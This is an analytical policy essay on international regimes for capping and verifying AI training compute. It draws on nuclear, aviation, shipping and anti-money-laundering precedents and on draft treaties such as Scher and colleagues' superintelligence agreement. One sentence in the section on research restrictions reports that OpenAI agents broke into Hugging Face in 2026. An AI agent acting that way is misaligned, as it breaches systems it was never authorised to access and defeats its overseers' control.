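Uranium carries evidence of what people have done to it. Its composition shows how far it has been enriched, and particles stay on walls and equipment for years, which is how inspectors came to question Iran about sites it had never declared. A chip, by contrast, looks the same after three months on a forbidden training run as it does after three months of processing customers' questions, so inspectors would need trustworthy records of its work. Chips would also be harder for customs officers to detect, because they give off no radiation for a port's detectors to pick up.

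Civilian use makes suspicion harder to justify for AI chips than for highly enriched uranium. The uranium has few peaceful uses, so an unexplained stock is alarming in itself. Companies use AI chips for medical research, advertising and thousands of other purposes. The same data center often serves many of these purposes, so an order to shut it down would hurt all of its customers.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than private ownership, since the IAEA already inspects private plants through agreements with their governments. Sastry and colleagues warn that even a visit to count chips could expose other secrets, and that current methods of monitoring the computations themselves are probably too intrusive for rival countries to accept. Operators of centrifuge plants had similar fears about their designs, and in 1983 several governments and the IAEA agreed on a compromise that allowed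 short, unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls under fixed procedures. Those inspectors only need to confirm what the machines are producing, however, whereas classifying a training run may require the information about the model that the developer most wants to protect.

Chips also age much faster than uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and physics sets the quantity needed for a bomb. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as developers improve their methods, so an agency would have to keep revising its threshold and tracking chips that companies replace every few years. One advantage is that a hidden stock of chips loses importance as newer ones appear, unlike Iran's missing uranium, which is as dangerous now as it was in June 2025.

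Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can use the model without training it, whereas a weapon design alone is rarely enough to make a bomb because the builder still needs the nuclear material. Gomes notes that smaller models already run on consumer hardware. If an agency discovered a forbidden training run after the developer had published the weights, it could punish the developer but could not recover the model.

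### The countries with the chips and the vetoes

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to the Epoch AI data that Gomes cites. If a compute agency copied the IAEA's procedure, it could report either country to the Security Council, but that country could veto any binding sanctions.

The NPT avoids this difficulty by exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards, so they admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer. An AI agreement with the same exemption for the leading AI powers would leave out most of the training runs it was meant to control. An agreement that covered those powers would need penalties that members could apply without the Security Council, and some draft treaties that borrow from the nuclear system try to provide them.

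Nuclear suppliers already use a penalty of this sort. Governments, not the IAEA, license nuclear exports, and 48 of them coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began to form after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group works much like the Wassenaar Arrangement, but since 1992 its guidelines have required most customers to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material before they can buy a reactor or its fuel. Accepting inspection therefore brings a commercial reward that the agency could not offer alone.

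Governments that control chip exports could make the same demand of countries that want to build data centres. It would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips, and the suppliers would have to avoid making exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted India from the inspection requirement after the United States pressed them to.

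## Proposals to certify countries and close markets to those that fail

Nuclear suppliers persuaded many countries to accept inspection by refusing to sell reactors to those that would not. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader version of this approach for AI. An International AI Organization would audit whether each country's regulator enforces agreed standards. Members would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed the audit and could stop selling them chips. The organisation itself would not impose fines. Governments have not created such a body, but similar arrangements have existed for decades in aviation, shipping and banking.

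### From standard to penalty

The organisation would first write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, that every member require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train with large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for its chips, protect its customers' models from theft, report frontier training runs and turn away unlicensed developers.

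The two numbers fit together fairly well. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the model threshold in about a month:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With B200s it would take less than two weeks, so a limit on the number of chips soon becomes too loose. Trager and colleagues note that a limit on total computing speed might work better.

Auditors would then check whether a country has put the standards into its law and whether its regulator can enforce them. Companies would normally deal only with their own regulator, mainly to protect their secrets. A government is more likely to show auditors its regulator's files than its leading company's models. But those files will not cover training runs the regulator doesn't know about. Auditors could partly make up for this by picking large data centres from electricity records and asking to see the licence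 for each.

A country that passed would receive a certificate covering its whole territory. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the country could lose its certificate for lax rules or for failing to enforce good ones. They discuss weighted voting, reserved seats for the leading AI countries and decisions by consensus, but leave the voting rule open. The choice matters because under consensus one ally could protect a failing country, much as Russia has blocked new entries on the Wassenaar list.

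Customs officers and courts in each member country would apply the penalties. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse export licences for chips going to those countries. National regulators would bear most of the cost. The central body would need money for standards, audits and help for weaker members.

### Making enforcement a condition of membership

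In the weaker version of the plan, members choose whether to adopt the trade bans, while in the stronger version a country must write the bans into its own law before it can be certified. This requirement addresses the free-rider problem that caused the American requisitions to fail, because a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate and its access to every other member's market. Trager and colleagues argue that enforcement would happen by default, and that governments would have to act together to avoid it.

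The same rule makes the scheme fragile if a large member leaves. Suppose four members account for 50%, 20%, 15% and 15% of the AI market, and the largest quits. The second country can stay and keep access to the two smallest, worth 30%, or leave and trade with the largest, worth 50%. If it leaves too, each of the last two must choose between a partner worth 15% and two worth 70%. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's departure could set off such a cascade, after which the scheme might survive only in its weaker form. The rule also gives outsiders a strong reason to join a group that already has most of the market.

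Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Governments may be more willing to attach such penalties to treaties they already intend to keep, so the penalties may not fully explain these treaties' success.

### Aviation: one country checks another's regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 members, writes minimum safety standards and audits whether governments oversee their airlines and airports properly. ICAO bases the audits on eight "critical elements" of a state's safety oversight, which its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground an airline.

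The United States uses ICAO's standards to run its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry an American airline's flight code. Under the *IASA Results Definitions*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets the standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The rating applies to the authority, so a well-run airline can suffer because its government employs too few inspectors. Good laws are not enough, because the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor’s Checklist* (2025) tells assessors to ask for evidence of licensing work that the authority has completed.

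The penalties increase in stages. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, an outline of the programme, explains that airlines from a deficient country may not expand their American services while the two governments consult. If the country does not fix the problems in a reasonable time, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke its airlines' permission to fly. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones until September 2023. American airlines could still expand on the same routes, which gave them a commercial advantage.

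Separate assessments can also reach different conclusions. ICAO lifted its warning about Thailand in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's top rating until April 2025. An AI certificate might have just as little effect if each large market insisted on its own review.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly in that time, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the audits. There is better evidence that the system can help a weak authority. After a critical 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO sent staff and experts from four countries to train officials there, and the authorities resolved the safety concern.

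### Shipping: inspectors wait in port

A ship sails under the law of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. Owners can choose a country with low fees and light supervision, even if the ship rarely goes there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits whether its member states, including flag states, apply its conventions, but relies on governments to act on what it finds.

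Port officials provide a second check by boarding foreign ships under regional agreements and detaining those that are unsafe. The 1982 Paris agreement, which covers ports in Europe and Canada, publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships with poorly rated flags tend to face more inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. This gives owners a reason to avoid the worst registries. Trager and colleagues note that even ships from countries with good records may face costly inspections and delays after dealing with ports in noncompliant countries.

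Port inspection works because officials can examine the ship itself, whatever its flag state has certified. When a company uses a foreign AI model over the internet, there is no shipment to inspect. Customs officers cannot tell from a finished car which models its designers used, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's records. AI rules would also share an evasion problem with shipping, where a banned ship can keep trading between ports that accept it. Old tankers with doubtful registrations and insurance now carry large amounts of sanctioned oil this way.

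### Money laundering: a public list that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review each government's laws and results. FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on the blacklist, which have not agreed to do so.

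Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction, but banks respond to it because business with a listed country costs more to check and carries more legal risk. Some banks drop customers there. Governments therefore get much of the effect of a sanction without having to agree on one.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF grey-lists a country. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows a quarter around the time of listing.

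Kida and Paetzold's main sample covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, and FATF grey-listed 28 of them. Because investors may leave a country for reasons unrelated to the list, the study started with 2,842 possible control variables, including credit ratings, exchange rates and global interest rates. It narrowed them down with a statistical method called double-selection lasso, which selects the variables that best predict capital inflows and those that best predict grey-listing. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect of listing while controlling for both sets.

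The result is statistically strong, but its size is uncertain. Observations around a listing make up only 0.7% of the data. The baseline covers three quarters on each side of the announcement, and the estimate falls to 4.8% when this is narrowed to one quarter on each side. The controls are mainly economic, so they might miss a corruption scandal that worried both FATF and investors. Earlier studies found mixed effects, and some found almost none.

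**A newer estimate is smaller.** *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, estimates that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. In the same example country, that would be $325 million to $650 million. The paper also compares flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. These estimates are meant to isolate the effect of formal listing, and leave out some of the damage done earlier, when banks learn that a review is going badly. The effect was concentrated in developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

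Only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned after FATF removed a country from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A lasting loss gives governments a strong reason to avoid being listed, but it reduces the reward for reform once they are listed.

### Good laws and weak enforcement

The figures above measure what listing costs a country, not whether money laundering falls. Lagarda and Verastegui say this about their own results. A government can often get off a list, or stay off it, by passing laws.

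Trager and colleagues cite FATF's finding that 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures mostly describe laws and regulations. In the same review, about half of the countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only about a tenth were identifying them effectively. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance" while doing real economic harm.

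FATF has responded by also rating countries on 11 practical outcomes, and its latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on them. Auditors of AI compute rules would need the same kind of evidence. A regulator might have to show which data centres it had inspected, which training runs it had questioned and what it did when a company gave false figures. A country that has imposed no penalties might have companies that all comply or a regulator that never checks, so auditors would have to check some cases themselves.

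### A large host with a weak regulator

A hypothetical country has 200,000 H100s in ten foreign-owned data centres and four officials to supervise them. It has copied the international standards into its law. All ten operators have licences, but the officials relied on the companies' own paperwork to grant them and have never inspected a site.

An audit would probably find this quickly, but learning what the data centres had been used for would be harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can divide its computing among several providers or countries. Each of the ten operators might see an ordinary job while the customer's combined training run exceeded the threshold. Four officials are unlikely to compare records from ten companies, and they could not demand records from a provider abroad.

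Before excluding the country, the organisation could offer help. Trager and colleagues suggest that it monitor companies on behalf of governments that ask, while the host government keeps the power to punish. The offer would also help show why the regulator is weak. A government that accepts foreign inspectors and acts on their findings probably lacked capacity. If it refuses, it may be protecting its data centres, though it may also have real worries about spying.

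Good supervision would cost little compared with the revenue from the chips. If the chips rent for an average of $2 an hour and are always in use, they bring in about $3.5 billion a year. A regulator with 100 staff costing $200,000 each would need $20 million, or about 0.6% of that. The government would still hesitate if customers had come because they were unsupervised, since enforcement might drive them away.

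If the country lost its certificate, the costs would spread well beyond its government:

- Local workers and power companies would lose business that they may have borrowed money to serve.
- The foreign owners, some probably from member countries, would have buildings full of chips and fewer customers.
- Companies in member countries would have to move their work, and hospitals or banks that relied on models running there might lose service at short notice.
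- Operators that had obeyed every rule would lose as much as those that had not.

Members would also suffer losses from excluding a large host, which would tempt them to overlook its failures. The United States would similarly find it painful to restrict trade with a country that tolerates chip diversion. Exclusion might also push the host towards suppliers outside the scheme and end whatever access the auditors had.

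A freeze modelled on American aviation practice seems a better first penalty. Members would stop sending new chips to the host country and signing new contracts there, but existing customers could stay. The penalty would grow as the host's chips aged, and few patients or bank customers would notice it. A freeze would not stop a dangerous training run on chips already in the country, so members would still need a faster measure for emergencies.

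### Whether trade law allows the bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's products. Trager and colleagues argue that the AI bans would still be lawful. The agreements on goods and services have exceptions for essential security and for measures necessary to protect life and health, provided the latter are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues add that the agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards, which would favour a common AI standard over one country's own. They acknowledge some debate about whether trade law covers AI at all.

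The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over an American law that banned shrimp from countries the government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme from every country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. They had also refused shrimp caught with the right equipment if the boats fished in the waters of an uncertified country. After the United States became more flexible and tried to negotiate, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

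An AI scheme would therefore be less open to legal challenge if it accepted different regulations that worked equally well, gave every country a fair hearing and let a well-supervised company in an uncertified country prove its own compliance. The last provision would weaken the scheme, however, because the best companies would have less reason to press their government for a better regulator if they could get individual certificates.

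Members could instead rely on the security exception, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that such claims are open to some review. Trade law is a weaker obstacle in practice because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block a ruling by appealing it. The excluded country might still retaliate with tariffs.

### Members too large to exclude

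Neither American nor European law requires a licence to train a large model, though Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading countries would adopt licensing or something close to it. If the founders applied the example standards as written, they would therefore have to refuse one another certificates. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would be the hardest to exclude.

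FATF has not been equally strict with every country. It has grey-listed Turkey and South Africa, both members of the G20 group of large economies, so size is not complete protection. But it has never listed the United States, although a 2016 review gave the country the lowest rating for its rules on company ownership. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from doing so. Even if FATF listed the United States, banks around the world would find it very hard to avoid the dollar.

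Trager and colleagues would give the most advanced AI countries reserved seats on the organisation's board, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade them to join, but it would also help them write standards they already meet. One safeguard would be to publish every audit in full, including those of the founders, so that smaller members could see whether they were losing trade over faults that the organisation excused in larger ones.

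### Military training and copied weights

The proposal covers only civilian AI because, Trager and colleagues reason, private companies were building most advanced models and arms control would take much longer to negotiate. AI laws often exempt defence and national security, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found in several of the countries it surveyed. International aviation rules also exempt military aircraft, which air traffic controllers can usually distinguish from airliners. Military training runs are harder to identify because they may use the same chips and code as commercial ones, so a government could protect a favoured developer by calling its work military. Members could limit this abuse by requiring each government to declare how many chips it had reserved for military use, but not what it was using them for.

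Rules on model weights are harder to enforce than rules on aviation or banking. Officials can apply rules to an airliner when it lands and to most large payments when they pass through a bank, but published weights can spread without passing through any similar checkpoint. An import ban could stop a large company from openly selling a product built on an unlicensed model, because the company has records to inspect and assets to lose. The ban would do little to stop a small group from using the model in private.

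Chip export restrictions and data centre licences apply before or during training, so they do not depend on catching a file at the border. They are easier to enforce than the rest of the scheme, but would matter less if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips.

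## Draft treaties that cap training compute

Some draft treaties go much further than licensing large data centres and would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. The most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would also put nearly every sizeable group of AI chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as best guesses.

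### What developers could still train

Article IV sets different rules for different amounts of training compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
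- For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, further training may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

The last rule exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Under the rule, people could keep using these models but could not lawfully improve them much.

The cap is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Some developers had already exceeded it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and because they wanted a margin for better training methods.

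The middle band would affect countries that have no say in running the agreement. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. The company could use only training methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also allow exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

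### Why the limit is 16 chips

Article V requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At 40% utilisation, they would reach the level that requires approval in:

10²² ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.58 million seconds ≈ 18 days

The cap is 100 times higher, so reaching it would take about 1,830 days, or five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Under the draft's definition, each 8-bit operation counts in full, so a developer who uses 8-bit arithmetic reaches the cap sooner but can't do more operations under it.

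The table uses the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 160 | 1.8 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

A developer could try to evade the limit by putting 16 chips in each of ten buildings and training one model across all of them. The draft would treat the ten sites as a single group, because it counts chips that work together on a job wherever they are. But no site would need to be declared on its own, so inspectors would first have to discover the connection. The developer could reach the cap in six months. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

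### National governments and their 120 days

National governments would do most of the work. Within 120 days, each would have to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory, move the chips to declared facilities where necessary, and send the central register their locations and serial numbers. Each government would also update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are under monitoring. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips too, but would use them remotely.

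Officials could search sales records, interview technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. In the United States, the government could take private chips for public use if it paid compensation. Each country would also need an agency to stop prohibited AI research and punish people who carried it out. The draft lets each country decide the size of the penalties, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter violations.

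Article V's 120-day deadline doesn't match the plan in the appendix. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years, so a country that followed this schedule would be breaking Article V from day 121. Two years is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

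Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If Chinese officials failed to find just 1,000 of them, 1% of the low estimate, someone who assembled those chips in one place could reach the training compute cap in about a month.

New chips would be easier to control because few factories make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join, as in the certification plan. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could not easily sign a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

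### A council that starts with two members

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and decide by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and revise the technical rules. Either the United States or China could veto any decision of the technical body.

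The draft would allow quick changes to a threshold. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the treaty's council extended it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU normally have three months to object before a delegated act can change the threshold, and the American states would each have to pass a new law. However, members outside the treaty's council would have little influence. The council could even amend the treaty without their consent, which many countries whose parliaments must approve treaty changes could not accept.

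Only council members would pay for the common budget, in shares agreed between themselves. This avoids several problems of the American requisitions. A small country would have no quota to withhold, and declaring more chips would not raise its bill. But the whole budget would depend on two rival governments. Either could block it or stop paying, and the draft has no penalty for arrears. Some checking would continue even then, because each government would also run its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to share all its information with both governments.

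### From a complaint to an attack

A dispute under the draft could escalate in four steps:

1. One member tells another of its concern. The other must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The complaining member can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
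3. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Any member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first.

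The timetable is fast enough for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which needs a month to reach the cap. With 10,000 chips, a developer could finish the run before its government's explanation was due. Inspectors based at a declared site would notice such a run sooner, but they could not overpower the guards. The draft allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, but using them would also require the council's consent.

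The draft does not require an accused council member to abstain, so the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of a data centre on its territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, and any council call for sanctions against it. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

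Step 4 needs no vote in advance, so any member could in principle act alone against a council member. Few countries would dare to attack the United States or China, and those two would risk nuclear war by attacking each other. Hamilton's objection to using force against an American state applies much more strongly here. Under the draft, members should not regard a proportionate attack as a provocation, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might well ignore that. The council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could block any finding against itself.

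Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, though they caution that precedents show only that something is possible, not that it works. The strikes damaged nuclear sites, but inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. The draft treaty would gather chips in known places, partly to make them easier to disable, so a government that feared attack, as Iran did, might refuse to join.

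The vetoes also give each power some peaceful ways to put pressure on the other. Transfers of chipmaking equipment need the council's consensus, so China could stop the United States from importing new machines from the Netherlands. Chinese inspectors could also refuse to approve American training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither measure requires proof of a violation. Both would have little effect on chips already in American data centres, and either side could use such measures simply to hold back a commercial competitor.

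Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that no agreement can work without these two governments and that a small group can act faster. These are good reasons to give both governments a seat, but weaker reasons to let either vote on its own case. Making the accused government abstain would not be enough, because the accuser would then decide alone. The council would need a few other members, or an independent official with the power to order an inspection.

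### Leaving the agreement

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and kept its reactors. The draft tries to prevent a similar exit by requiring a year's notice. During that year, the departing country must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or place them under "Executive Council-approved control". Afterwards, other members could still attack any project there that aimed to build superintelligence.

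A country willing to give up its chips would have little reason to leave. One that wanted to keep them could refuse to hand them over, and the other members would again have to rely on sanctions and force. The clause is weakest against the United States and China, because a departing council member would keep its veto during the notice year and could block any plan for where its chips should go.

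Scher and colleagues discuss stronger arrangements but leave them out. Each power could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running. The two powers could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. All of these would work faster than sanctions, but they would also give a rival the means to shut down a country's hospitals and banks if those relied on the same chips.

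### Two proposals with less machinery

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier but left enforcement to each government. Parties would report where they had large concentrations of chips and regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency and a procedure for outside inspections.

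| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Extra rules from | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Central body | Council and technical body | An agency, still to be negotiated |
| Funding | Council members | Not specified |
| Disputes | Council, by consensus | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months, and large chip clusters given up | 6 months |

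Miotti's treaty would take effect once two countries had ratified it, so if neither had a large data centre, it could come into force without stopping any training runs. If a party did nothing about a company that broke the cap, the other parties could negotiate with that party or report the suspected development to the Security Council, but like the American Congress under the Articles of Confederation, they could not act against the company themselves.

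Miotti's wording also causes problems. He defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a company that trains with 16-bit arithmetic, as many do, could argue that most of its work does not count. The ban covers possessing and using models as well as developing them, so keeping a copy of a published model above the cap would be illegal. Scher and colleagues avoid both problems by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses and by allowing people to run existing models.

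Any such treaty should include Miotti's requirement that each country have a plan for halting a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and test that plan regularly. A test would show the other members whether a government could stop a data centre, which they could not learn from reading its law.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) relies more on chip suppliers. He would cap the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it, through legal requirements and security features built into the chips. A limit agreed between countries would bind companies once each country had made it law. The chips could then block any use beyond the limit, so a weak national regulator would matter less. Chips already in use might lack these features, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to find the existing stock first.

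### Cheaper training and watched researchers

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at today's cap with:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is below the threshold for reporting a run, and 16 H100s could do it in about a week. Sudden advances could shorten this further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

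The draft treaty restricts research as well as training, since the chip rules would slowly stop working otherwise. It bans or monitors work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing research on particular uses such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But they also put attendance at the top AI conferences at around 70,000, and acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The research ban is much harder to enforce than the chip rules because inspectors can track chips from the factory but have no comparable way to track ideas.

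A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. When drafting the treaty, Scher and colleagues judged that models from August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If later models can, they say, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would be more intrusive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on models that had already been trained, and a lower cap now would not remove those models.

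To enforce restrictions on research, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists in any member country, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. A government could misuse this information, for instance by declaring a critic's research illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. The draft also offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation.

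The comparison persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence soon, but the monitoring would begin as soon as the agreement took effect. The proposed limits on surveillance would be more convincing if a researcher could appeal to an independent court, but the draft does not give individuals that right.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most obvious objection is that neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose starting with smaller steps. The two governments would first make a joint declaration and share information, then set up secure channels, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap and test ways of checking compliance only after taking these steps.

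By early December 2026, the United States and China had taken some of the easiest steps. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

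Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

None of these reported terms limits training compute or provides for chip counts or inspections. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations". According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may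 be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the two governments had yet to settle the details of even the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to make these reports, and of the three state laws that do, only California's was in force in December 2026.

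## How a central body could check compliance in its members' data centres

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want to know what the other's data centres were doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not verify compliance with such rules today but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: that developers can spread one training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute needed, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

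### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the training that it declared?
- Did that training follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large job?
- Does anyone have a large data centre that nobody declared?

A violator will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three questions but only 30% under the last, a careful violator will build an undeclared data centre and face about a 30% chance of being caught. Better instruments in the declared sites would not raise that chance.

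Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: features built into the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, any one layer would be enough to answer all four questions, so a failure in one would not leave a gap. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, while the technical ones still need research. Their working paper, from the research organisation RAND, has not had formal peer review.

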